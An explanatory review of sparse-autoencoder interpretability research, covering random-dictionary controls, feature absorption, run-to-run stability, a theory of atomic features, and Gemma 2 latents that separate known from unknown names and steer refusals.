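The open releases use smaller dictionaries than Anthropic and OpenAI did, but they cover many more layers, so researchers can follow a signal through a model and find where it is clearest. Their smaller dictionaries probably have fewer latents for rare concepts.

Even in larger collections, labels do not reliably predict the effects of steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a Qwen-Scope latent whose strongest examples were statements by AI systems that they lack thoughts or emotions. If the latent produced such disclaimers, lowering it should make them rarer and raising it should not. On eight questions about the model's identity, disclaimers became rarer at both extremes. With the latent raised, one answer to "Are you sentient?" described the model as deep in contemplation. The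 label therefore failed to predict the effect of steering, unlike the label of Sonnet's code-error latent. The result does not show what the latent normally does, because extreme steering can disrupt any behaviour and the researchers applied a dictionary for the base model to the chat model.

Combining many latents does not remove the problem. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained nine small dictionaries on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and used one of them to build two directions, one that predicted the model's tendency to use tools and another that predicted its tendency to take risks. Each prediction explained about 79 per cent of the variance. Steering with the first direction made the model use more tools, but steering with the second suppressed its activity without making it take more risks.

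## Random dictionaries on Gemma 2: testing whether the features are real

Readable labels and successful interventions, the usual evidence that a latent corresponds to something a model represents, show little if a dictionary that has learned almost nothing can produce them too. Korznikov and colleagues tested this possibility on Gemma 2 2B by holding parts of the SAE at random values and training the rest. The partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones on three standard tests. In a separate experiment on artificial data, three of four types of SAE missed more than 90 per cent of the features.

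### Recovering planted features

The true features of a real model are unknown, so no one can count how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built synthetic activations from 3,200 invented features, each with its own direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features, which were active independently of one another. The team trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on these activations, with settings suited to the data, and counted how many of the feature directions closely matched the direction of a latent.

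When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. In real text, a few concepts are very common and most are rare. When the features followed this pattern, TopK recovered 43 per cent. The other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, or fewer than 300 features, but still explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most features, because the common ones produce most of the activity. If a feature's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, for example, the most common 8 per cent of 3,200 features would account for 71 per cent of all activations, and an SAE could miss the rest with only a modest loss of explained variance.

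The artificial data are more crowded than real activations, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions compared with 160 active latents in Gemma's 2,304. However, TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that crowding alone does not prevent recovery. The artificial data also lack the correlations found in real features, which tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. They measured recovery by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With 100 active latents, TopK explained 95 per cent of the variance, and its best matches with the true features had an average similarity of 0.83. BatchTopK explained 89 per cent, but its average similarity was only 0.49.

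These experiments show that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. They cannot measure what share of Gemma's features an SAE finds, because that depends on how those features are actually arranged.

### Three controls on real activations

For the tests on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries on 500 million tokens and compared them with three controls:

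- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. Only the encoder learns, so training can change when a latent is active but not what it adds to the reconstruction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder:** random numbers determine when each latent is active, and training only chooses the direction that goes with it.

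The team designed the soft-frozen control after observing an ordinary training run. After 5 per cent of the run, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The team suspected that SAEs reconstruct activations mainly by combining nearly random directions well.

They compared the dictionaries on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 randomly chosen latents, and a second copy of the model used each label to pick out which of 100 new passages activated the latent. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

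For probing, the team looked for the latent that best separated texts with a given property, such as a profession, a language or a news topic, from texts without it. They then measured how accurately a classifier could detect the property from that latent alone.

In the editing test, researchers take the activation for "Paris" and replace some of its latent values with those for "Tokyo", using a learned rule to choose which ones. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others.

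The best control on each test scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. For probing the figures were 0.69 and 0.72, and for editing 0.73 and 0.72. No single control produced all of these scores, as the detailed results for BatchTopK at layer 12 show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
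| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The random directions in the table's frozen decoder came from a distribution with the same overall shape as Gemma's activations, so even this control used some information about the model.

The team repeated the comparison at a later layer of Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3 8B, with three training runs for each dictionary. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. A typical control was therefore measurably worse than a trained SAE, though the best one came close.

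### Why random parts score so well

Each test has a weakness that helps the controls. The interpretability test, for example, depends only on when a latent is active. Both versions of the frozen decoder have a trained encoder, which can learn to detect a real concept even if the latent's direction is nearly random. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for this test, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. Labels therefore seem to reflect something the encoder learns, though the test cannot show whether the model uses it.

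The probing test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will match a topic by chance. Using five latents widened the gap between the trained SAE and the best control from 0.03 to 0.05, which is still small.

On the editing test, an edit that changes nothing scores about one half, because it fails to change the chosen fact but preserves all the others. One control in Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. At the later layer of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which means that none of them could edit facts well.

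The soft-frozen decoder's success at layer 12 is harder to dismiss, because 0.73 is well above one half. A soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal about a real feature without matching it exactly. Its direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the decoder's directions cannot have found real features, because they calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of one of the 73,728 random starting points is less than one in 10³¹⁵, but this rules out only an exact match.

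The team also tried a limit of 0.95, which by the same arithmetic allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to the starting point. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops show that the tests barely depend on how accurately the directions match real features.

### A narrower conclusion

If a partly random dictionary can pass a test, passing it is not enough to show that a latent is real. The result also cannot show that the trained latents are false, since a test this lenient would give similar scores whether or not they were real.

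The paper's conclusion changed accordingly. In the February 2026 version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Their November 2026 revision presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This narrower claim, which they had already made in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, fits the evidence better.

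Other work suggests the tests are weak. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures failed several checks, and the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data as any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. The same precaution would help research on self-knowledge. After searching a dictionary for the latent that best separates known from unknown names, a researcher could repeat the search in a partly random dictionary and compare the best latents from each.

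### Interpretable latents in random transformers

The controls randomize the SAE, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of a similar size, then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. Although the randomized models had learned nothing about language, their SAE latents often had interpretability scores close to those from the trained models, especially for the larger models.

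This happens because a random network still processes each word consistently. If "bank" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, the network scrambles that list in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on "bank". That latent would get an accurate label and a high score. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

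The latents did differ in how abstract they were. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they usually remained tied to one token or a few. Such a narrow response could explain a latent for one particular name, but it could not easily explain a latent for unfamiliar names in general, which would be active on names that share no tokens.

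### Tests that trained dictionaries pass

Some tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Each task is to find the correct match for an item, for example in formal mathematics or among terms in different languages. The score is 1 if the correct match ranks first, one half if it ranks second, and so on. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in 16 of 17 comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.55 on formal mathematics. The random dictionary did worse than the model's original activations on every task.

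Human labels can also help test whether features are real. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents in image models with concepts that people have marked in the pictures. Some of the resulting scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs and random activations, but others hardly changed, and one was higher for an untrained SAE.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested how latents affect a model's output. They used the weights of the SAE and the model to predict which tokens each latent makes more likely. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of latents favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They then set such latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the score of each latent's most favoured token changed. The change was larger than for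 a comparison latent in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer.

Part of this result follows from how Liu and Deng selected the latents, because they compared those whose directions pointed towards particular tokens with those whose directions did not. The result still shows that these latents affect the output as their weights predict, which a label based only on the texts that activate a latent doesn't show.

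### Splitting and absorption

A latent can reflect something real and still not match the concept in its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

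Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with how many of the real cases it detects, is 0.81. But the latent is inactive on "short", even though Gemma can spell the word. A separate latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" information instead. It points only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but on "short" it is about five times as active as the main S latent usually is, so it contributes a similar amount.

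To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent while Gemma was naming the first letter of the word. This affected Gemma's tendency to answer S much more than removing any other latent did. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent beforehand, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. A single latent that combines "starts with S" and "short" can rebuild the activation exactly at a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, just as the diagonal latent did in the two-number example. The penalty is lower because "short" always starts with S, and the same problem can affect any concept that has special cases.

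Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was unlikely to be enough to solve absorption.

### Disagreement between training runs

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting numbers. They paired latents across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30 per cent of latents were shared for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for smaller dictionaries on Pythia 160M.

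One Pythia dictionary, for instance, had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87). Its closest available partner in the second dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words, with a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only the second dictionary would not have found the citation latent. Even after nine runs, about 35 per cent of latents had appeared in only one of them.

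In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to study which latents reappear across training runs. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, dictionaries and matching rules were different. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

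Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This ratio roughly compensates for how rarely unstable latents are active. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words or punctuation.

Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region differently. If a signal that the model doesn't know something lay in such a region, a probe might find it in every run even if no single latent reliably did.

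A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well before training has settled on a stable dictionary. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes training with limited computing power in which reconstruction had apparently stopped improving, but latents from different runs were hardly more alike than random directions. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random numbers, so similar latents in two of its layers are weak evidence that the latents are stable.

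### The case for atomic features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of a model's features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list may exist and that each dictionary finds only part of it. They call the entries in this list atoms.

Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a much longer list, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to identify which are present. If the atoms also occur in enough different combinations, the list is essentially unique. Any shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for a single activation. The team checked the proofs with Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

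Real dictionaries are much too small to hold every atom. The recovery principle describes which ones they should find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active. For a dictionary of m latents, let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom after the m most common. A well-trained dictionary with the right sparsity will recover atom i if:

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C does not depend on the size of the dictionary. An atom is safe if it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. In this account, two runs can disagree about rare features and still agree about common ones.

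The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m. Even with C equal to 1, that is about 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, and they think the theorem could be improved.

The principle leads to three predictions:

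1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should have latents for a general concept as well as for its special cases.

The last prediction conflicts with the usual view that larger dictionaries simply become more specific. Peng and colleagues explain it using the example of pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for one latent learns a general pet latent. With room for two, it learns one for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, it can represent all three concepts separately, so the general latent returns.

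The team tested these predictions with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73 per cent of latents for the Google model and 69 per cent for the Nvidia model had matches in all five larger dictionaries. This strongly supports the first prediction, but it covers fewer than 3,000 latents for each model and doesn't show how stable the great majority of latents in the largest dictionaries are.

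To test the second prediction, the team compared dictionaries trained on five collections of text, including one based on Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had matches. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and typically only about 1 per cent did. Similar texts alone therefore don't explain the overlap between the SAEs.

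They tested the third prediction on word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level of generality, recovery was best in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. The latent for the letter "a" is the clearest example of a general latent that disappears and returns. In the smallest dictionary, it detected 96 per cent of the cases beginning with "ab". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, it detected only 24 per cent, because a separate latent detected most of them instead. In the largest dictionary, it again detected 95 per cent, and "ab" also had its own latent.

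The general latent may have come back because the larger dictionaries had more active latents per text, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smallest, rather than because of their size. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active latents. Peng and colleagues think the same problem explains the clusters of similar latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, such as those for places near the Golden Gate Bridge.

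The theory makes the planted-feature results less surprising, since a dictionary that finds only the most common features would miss most of the planted ones. The theory also assumes a fixed limit on active latents for each input, which TopK enforces and the other three types do not. But TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random versions of TopK were competitive too. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less consistent between runs than the older ReLU design.

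Stability also doesn't prove that a feature comes from what the model has learned. Even in a random transformer, a latent tied to a single word might reappear in every run, because the pattern is already in the text.

The greatest uncertainty for research on hallucination is whether the results extend from embedding models to models that generate text. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly so that software can search by meaning. It doesn't answer questions, so it can't invent a fact or decline to give one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual streams of language models.

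## Gemma 2: features that separate known from unknown names

Gemma 2 can invent a fact about an unfamiliar name or decline to give one. Ferrando and colleagues searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that separate names Gemma has facts about from names it has no facts about. They found one that is active mainly on known names and another that is active mainly on unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name latent made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline to answer almost every question. A later audit of the same two latents confirmed that they track familiarity and can steer the model, but found little evidence that Gemma relies on either in ordinary use.

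### Sorting names into known and unknown

The names come from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and cover 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Wikidata also supplies the attributes that Gemma has to recall, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a film's director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast.

The team turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had Gemma complete it. A name counted as known if Gemma got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team discarded names with exactly one correct answer and used half of the rest to find latents, 10 per cent to choose settings and 40 per cent for the final tests.

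Some labels will be wrong because Gemma might guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a film but miss the attributes tested. The team accepted these errors because they only needed two clearly different groups. The labels also don't separate facts Gemma never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall, a distinction that Calderon and colleagues make. Leaving out names that fell between the two groups also makes known and unknown names easier to tell apart than they would be in the mixture users ask about.

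### Choosing a latent by its worst score

For each name, the team recorded which latents were active at its last token. They then gave every latent a separation score:

separation score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

To find latents for known names, they reversed the subtraction. A score of 1 means the latent is active on every name in one group and none in the other, and 0 means it is active equally often in both. The score ignores how strongly the latent is active. For an on-off signal like this, the AUROC equals (1 + score)/2, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

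A latent could score well by detecting only unfamiliar basketball players. To find general latents, the team calculated a separate score for each type of name, took each latent's lowest score, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters:

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
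| Latent B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Latent A has the better average but is nearly useless for cities. The rule selects latent B, which works moderately well for all four types.

In the 2B model, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The highest minimum scores across entity types also rose towards the middle layers, so latents in early layers tended to be weaker and more specialised. The team found similar patterns in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded any latent that was active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens, because it would not be specific to names. For the 2B model, they then chose a known-name latent in layer 13 and an unknown-name latent in layer 15.

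Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two top-scoring latents on 800 names reserved for testing, which guards against latents that scored well by luck. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-name latent and 0.745 for the unknown-name latent. Both are well above chance, but the unknown-name latent would make many mistakes as a detector.

### Misspelled names, new songs and predictable words

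In Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the known-name latent is active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name latent is active on "Michael Joordan", a city called Anthon and the altered song title "Turquoise Submarine". The latents also seem to work outside the four entity types used to choose them, judging by sentences about companies, landmarks and fantasy kingdoms.

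For a harder test, the team collected the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, a cutoff chosen to select songs the models should not know. In the 2B model, the unknown-name latent was active on 53 per cent of the titles and the known-name latent on 6 per cent. The difference is in the right direction, but the unknown-name latent missed almost half of the titles. The team acknowledged that some may have appeared in the training data before release. A new song can also share its title with an older one. The corresponding figures were 55 and 22 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, and 76 and 13 per cent for Llama.

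Famous names are easier to predict word by word, so a "known" latent might only detect that the latest token was predictable, rather than knowledge of the name. The team tested this by running the models on ordinary web text and comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model had given the token. In the 2B model, the correlations were 0.067 for the known-name latent and 0.000 for the unknown-name latent. The team called them negligible and rejected the explanation.

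That conclusion is safer for the unknown-name latent. The known-name latent was active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens, and a signal that is almost always off cannot correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If it is treated as simply on or off, the correlation is:

correlation = (difference in average probability ÷ standard deviation) × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. With p = 0.006, the square root is about 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 implies a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Tokens that activate the known-name latent therefore seem considerably more predictable than average. This doesn't prove that the latent detects predictability, because well-known names should be predictable anyway. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens were equally predictable.

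### Steering towards refusal and invention

Ferrando and colleagues used the chat model to test whether the latents affect what Gemma writes, because Google had trained it to decline some questions it could not answer. They turned the unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and used 100 questions about unknown names. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information or access to data.

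The team steered the model by adding a multiple of each latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When steered with the unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B declined almost 100 per cent of questions for every type of name. This steering could also make it decline questions about famous people, such as where LeBron James was born. Gemma normally answered Akron, Ohio, but with steering it replied that it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces.

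Steering with the known-name latent had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, Gemma normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. With steering, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birth date as 1 August 1994.

The multiples ranged from 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation. Gemma rescales each activation to a standard length before the next attention or MLP step. If the added vector is twice as long as the activation and at right angles to it, their sum is √5 times as long as the original activation, so rescaling leaves the original information at about 45 per cent of its usual strength. Steering with the ten random latents at the same layer and strength would weaken it by a similar amount. That comparison controls for the size of the change, but doesn't rule out that other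 latents with similar directions would work just as well.

The effect also depends on the steering strength. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented "Berlin, Germany". It still answered "Germany" at a strength of 100, but declined to answer at 200 and 300. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset play basketball. At much higher strengths its replies began with stray fragments of words.

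The team also removed the unknown-name latent's direction from Gemma's weights, and refusals fell sharply. Compared with steering, this is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction, because nothing pushes the activation to an extreme value. But the edit removes the direction at every token and in every layer, along with any overlapping part of other features, so the result doesn't show that Gemma depends on this one latent at the name's last token.

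Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results. Llama already declined most questions about unknown names, so the team also tested it on known names. Steering with the unknown-name latent increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but steering with the known-name latent did not.

### From the base model to the chat model

Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the 2B model come from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions. The direction that separates known from unknown names in the base model also controls refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused an existing familiarity signal instead of building a new one. This is plausible, since learning to connect an existing signal to a stock reply should take less training than learning to detect unfamiliar names from scratch.

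The steering result alone cannot establish this, however, because strong enough steering might cause refusals through a mechanism that the chat model doesn't normally use. A dictionary trained on the chat model might also contain a latent more closely tied to its refusals. Researchers can look for one in Gemma 3, using the chat-model dictionaries that *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes.

### Attention to the name

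The latents also affect how Gemma retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues first studied this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They ran Gemma on a sentence about a known player, "LeBron James joined the", and on the same sentence about the unknown Wilson Brown. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time, and measured how much this restored the model's preference for "Lakers" over its answer for Wilson Brown.

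The model recalls facts about a name in two main steps. Attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer, first gather the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then retrieve facts stored there and move them to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, do this for several types of name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard they favour words such as "Clippers" and "NBA", and for the song "Boombastic" they favour "Jamaican" and "reggae".

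Each head decides how much to take from each earlier token by comparing a query, which is a list of numbers from the current token, with a key from each earlier one. The better the match, the greater the share of attention:

attention to token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sⱼ is the match between the query and the key of token j. The key is computed from the earlier token's activation, so adding a direction at the name can change the match. In a hypothetical example, a head gives the name 50 per cent of its attention. If steering lowers the name's match by 1, that share falls to 27 per cent, and the head retrieves less information about the name.

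The two fact-fetching heads did pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced their attention even when the name was known, while steering with the known-name latent increased it. The team then compared the average change across all later heads with the changes caused by ten random latents, using 100 prompts:

| Model | Known-name latent raised attention significantly more | Unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly more |
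|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 comparisons | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The best unknown-name latent in the 9B model did hardly better than chance, although the second-best succeeded in nine comparisons. This makes the general finding more robust, but also shows that the latent that best separates names does not always have the most influence.

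These averages used a steering strength of 100 for the Gemma models, much lower than in the refusal tests. Based on Che and Li's measurements of the unknown-name latent in the 2B chat model, this strength would raise the latent's activation on a typical unknown name from about 5 to about 33, just above the highest natural value of 31.7. The objection that the steering was unnaturally strong therefore applies less to the attention results than to the refusal results.

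Less attention to a name explains why the model retrieves fewer facts, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses to answer. A model that could not retrieve a birth date might still generate a false one. Ferrando and colleagues showed that the same latent affects both attention and refusals, but they did not test whether the drop in attention causes the refusals.

### Asking Gemma whether it knows a name

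A model can decline a question by using information about whether a name is familiar, without reporting that information. To test whether Gemma would report it, the team asked about each name using questions like "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." They measured how much higher Gemma scored "Yes" than "No" as the next word. Gemma favoured "Yes" even for unknown names.

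Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced this preference for known names, and steering with the known-name latent increased it slightly for unknown ones. The 9B model behaved similarly. So the latents have some effect on Gemma's reports about itself, but not necessarily by changing whether it classifies the name as known. A direction linked to missing information might make "No" more likely after many kinds of question. The team compared the latents with a random one, but steering on yes-or-no questions unrelated to familiarity would help to test this.

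Overclaiming also occurs in models other than the small ones from 2024. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20 per cent of invented names as specific people. The models also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the public figures they resembled. This is usually helpful, but the same tolerance could lead a model to accept a name it should question.

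The opposite problem appears in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that unfamiliar names could be identified almost perfectly from the models' activations at every model size, yet the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers.

### Testing the latents at natural values

A latent that changes refusals when researchers push it far beyond its usual values may do little at the values it normally takes. Che and Li tested this in the 2B chat model. They first repeated the original steering, at a strength of 400, on 400 questions about unknown names. Another language model judged the replies and did not count a reply as a refusal if it still gave an answer. By this measure, refusals rose from 33 to 79 per cent. The original phrase-matching rule would have counted 92 per cent of the same steered replies as refusals. Part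 of the original near-100 per cent figure may therefore come from its scoring rule, but the effect is still large.

They then fixed the unknown-name latent at chosen values, at the last token of the name only, for another 400 questions:

| Value of the latent | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (typically about 5) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by the original steering | 49.0% |

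The 1.5-point rise at the natural value is too small to distinguish from no effect. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 in the repeat of the original method. That method also changes every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt, so much of its effect probably comes from those later tokens rather than the point where the latent activates on the name.

Che and Li also swapped latents' natural values between prompts. They matched 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. Gemma declined 41 more of the unknown-name questions than of the known-name questions, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. If a latent is responsible for this difference, copying its value from the unknown-name prompt into the known-name prompt should add refusals, and copying it the other way should remove them.

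For comparison, they made the same swaps with a direction found without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation for one group of names from the average for the other. They tested such directions in both Gemma and Llama:

| Swapped value | Share of the difference added to known names | Share removed from unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
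| Average-difference direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average-difference direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

In Gemma, copying the unknown-name latent's value added only about five refusals and removed about three. None of the four single-latent effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing the broader direction had a much larger effect. Gemma's refusals therefore seem to depend on information about familiarity at the name's last token, but most of that information lies outside these two latents. In Llama, the direction could produce refusals but was hardly necessary for them, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

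The method can detect large effects. When Che and Li applied it to 147 latents for grammatical agreement in a small Pythia model, swapping the latents' values transferred about 95 per cent of the difference between singular and plural verbs.

Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses a familiar name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it uses a rare name for the same thing, such as "BFP4F". A third test measured how much of this gain comes from the known-name latent. Across 500 pairs of names, the gain was 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole activation from the familiar name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The useful information was therefore in the activation at that token, but not in the latent's value.

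These results weaken the claim that Gemma uses the two latents but don't refute it. The swap covered only 148 pairs in one small model, so it could have missed moderate effects. It also changed only one token in one layer, which could explain why the swaps didn't have the large effect that the original weight removal did. In a comparison test on a direction for refusing instructions, removing it at a single place lowered refusals by about 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

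Detecting unfamiliar names and steering refusals may also require different directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found a direction that, from layer 5 onwards, perfectly separated real names from invented ones. Steering with it barely increased refusals and made fabrication worse. The direction that controlled refusals was a weak detector, and its cosine similarity to the detection direction was only 0.12 to 0.20. Turning the detection direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one kind of refusal from 13 to 60 per cent.

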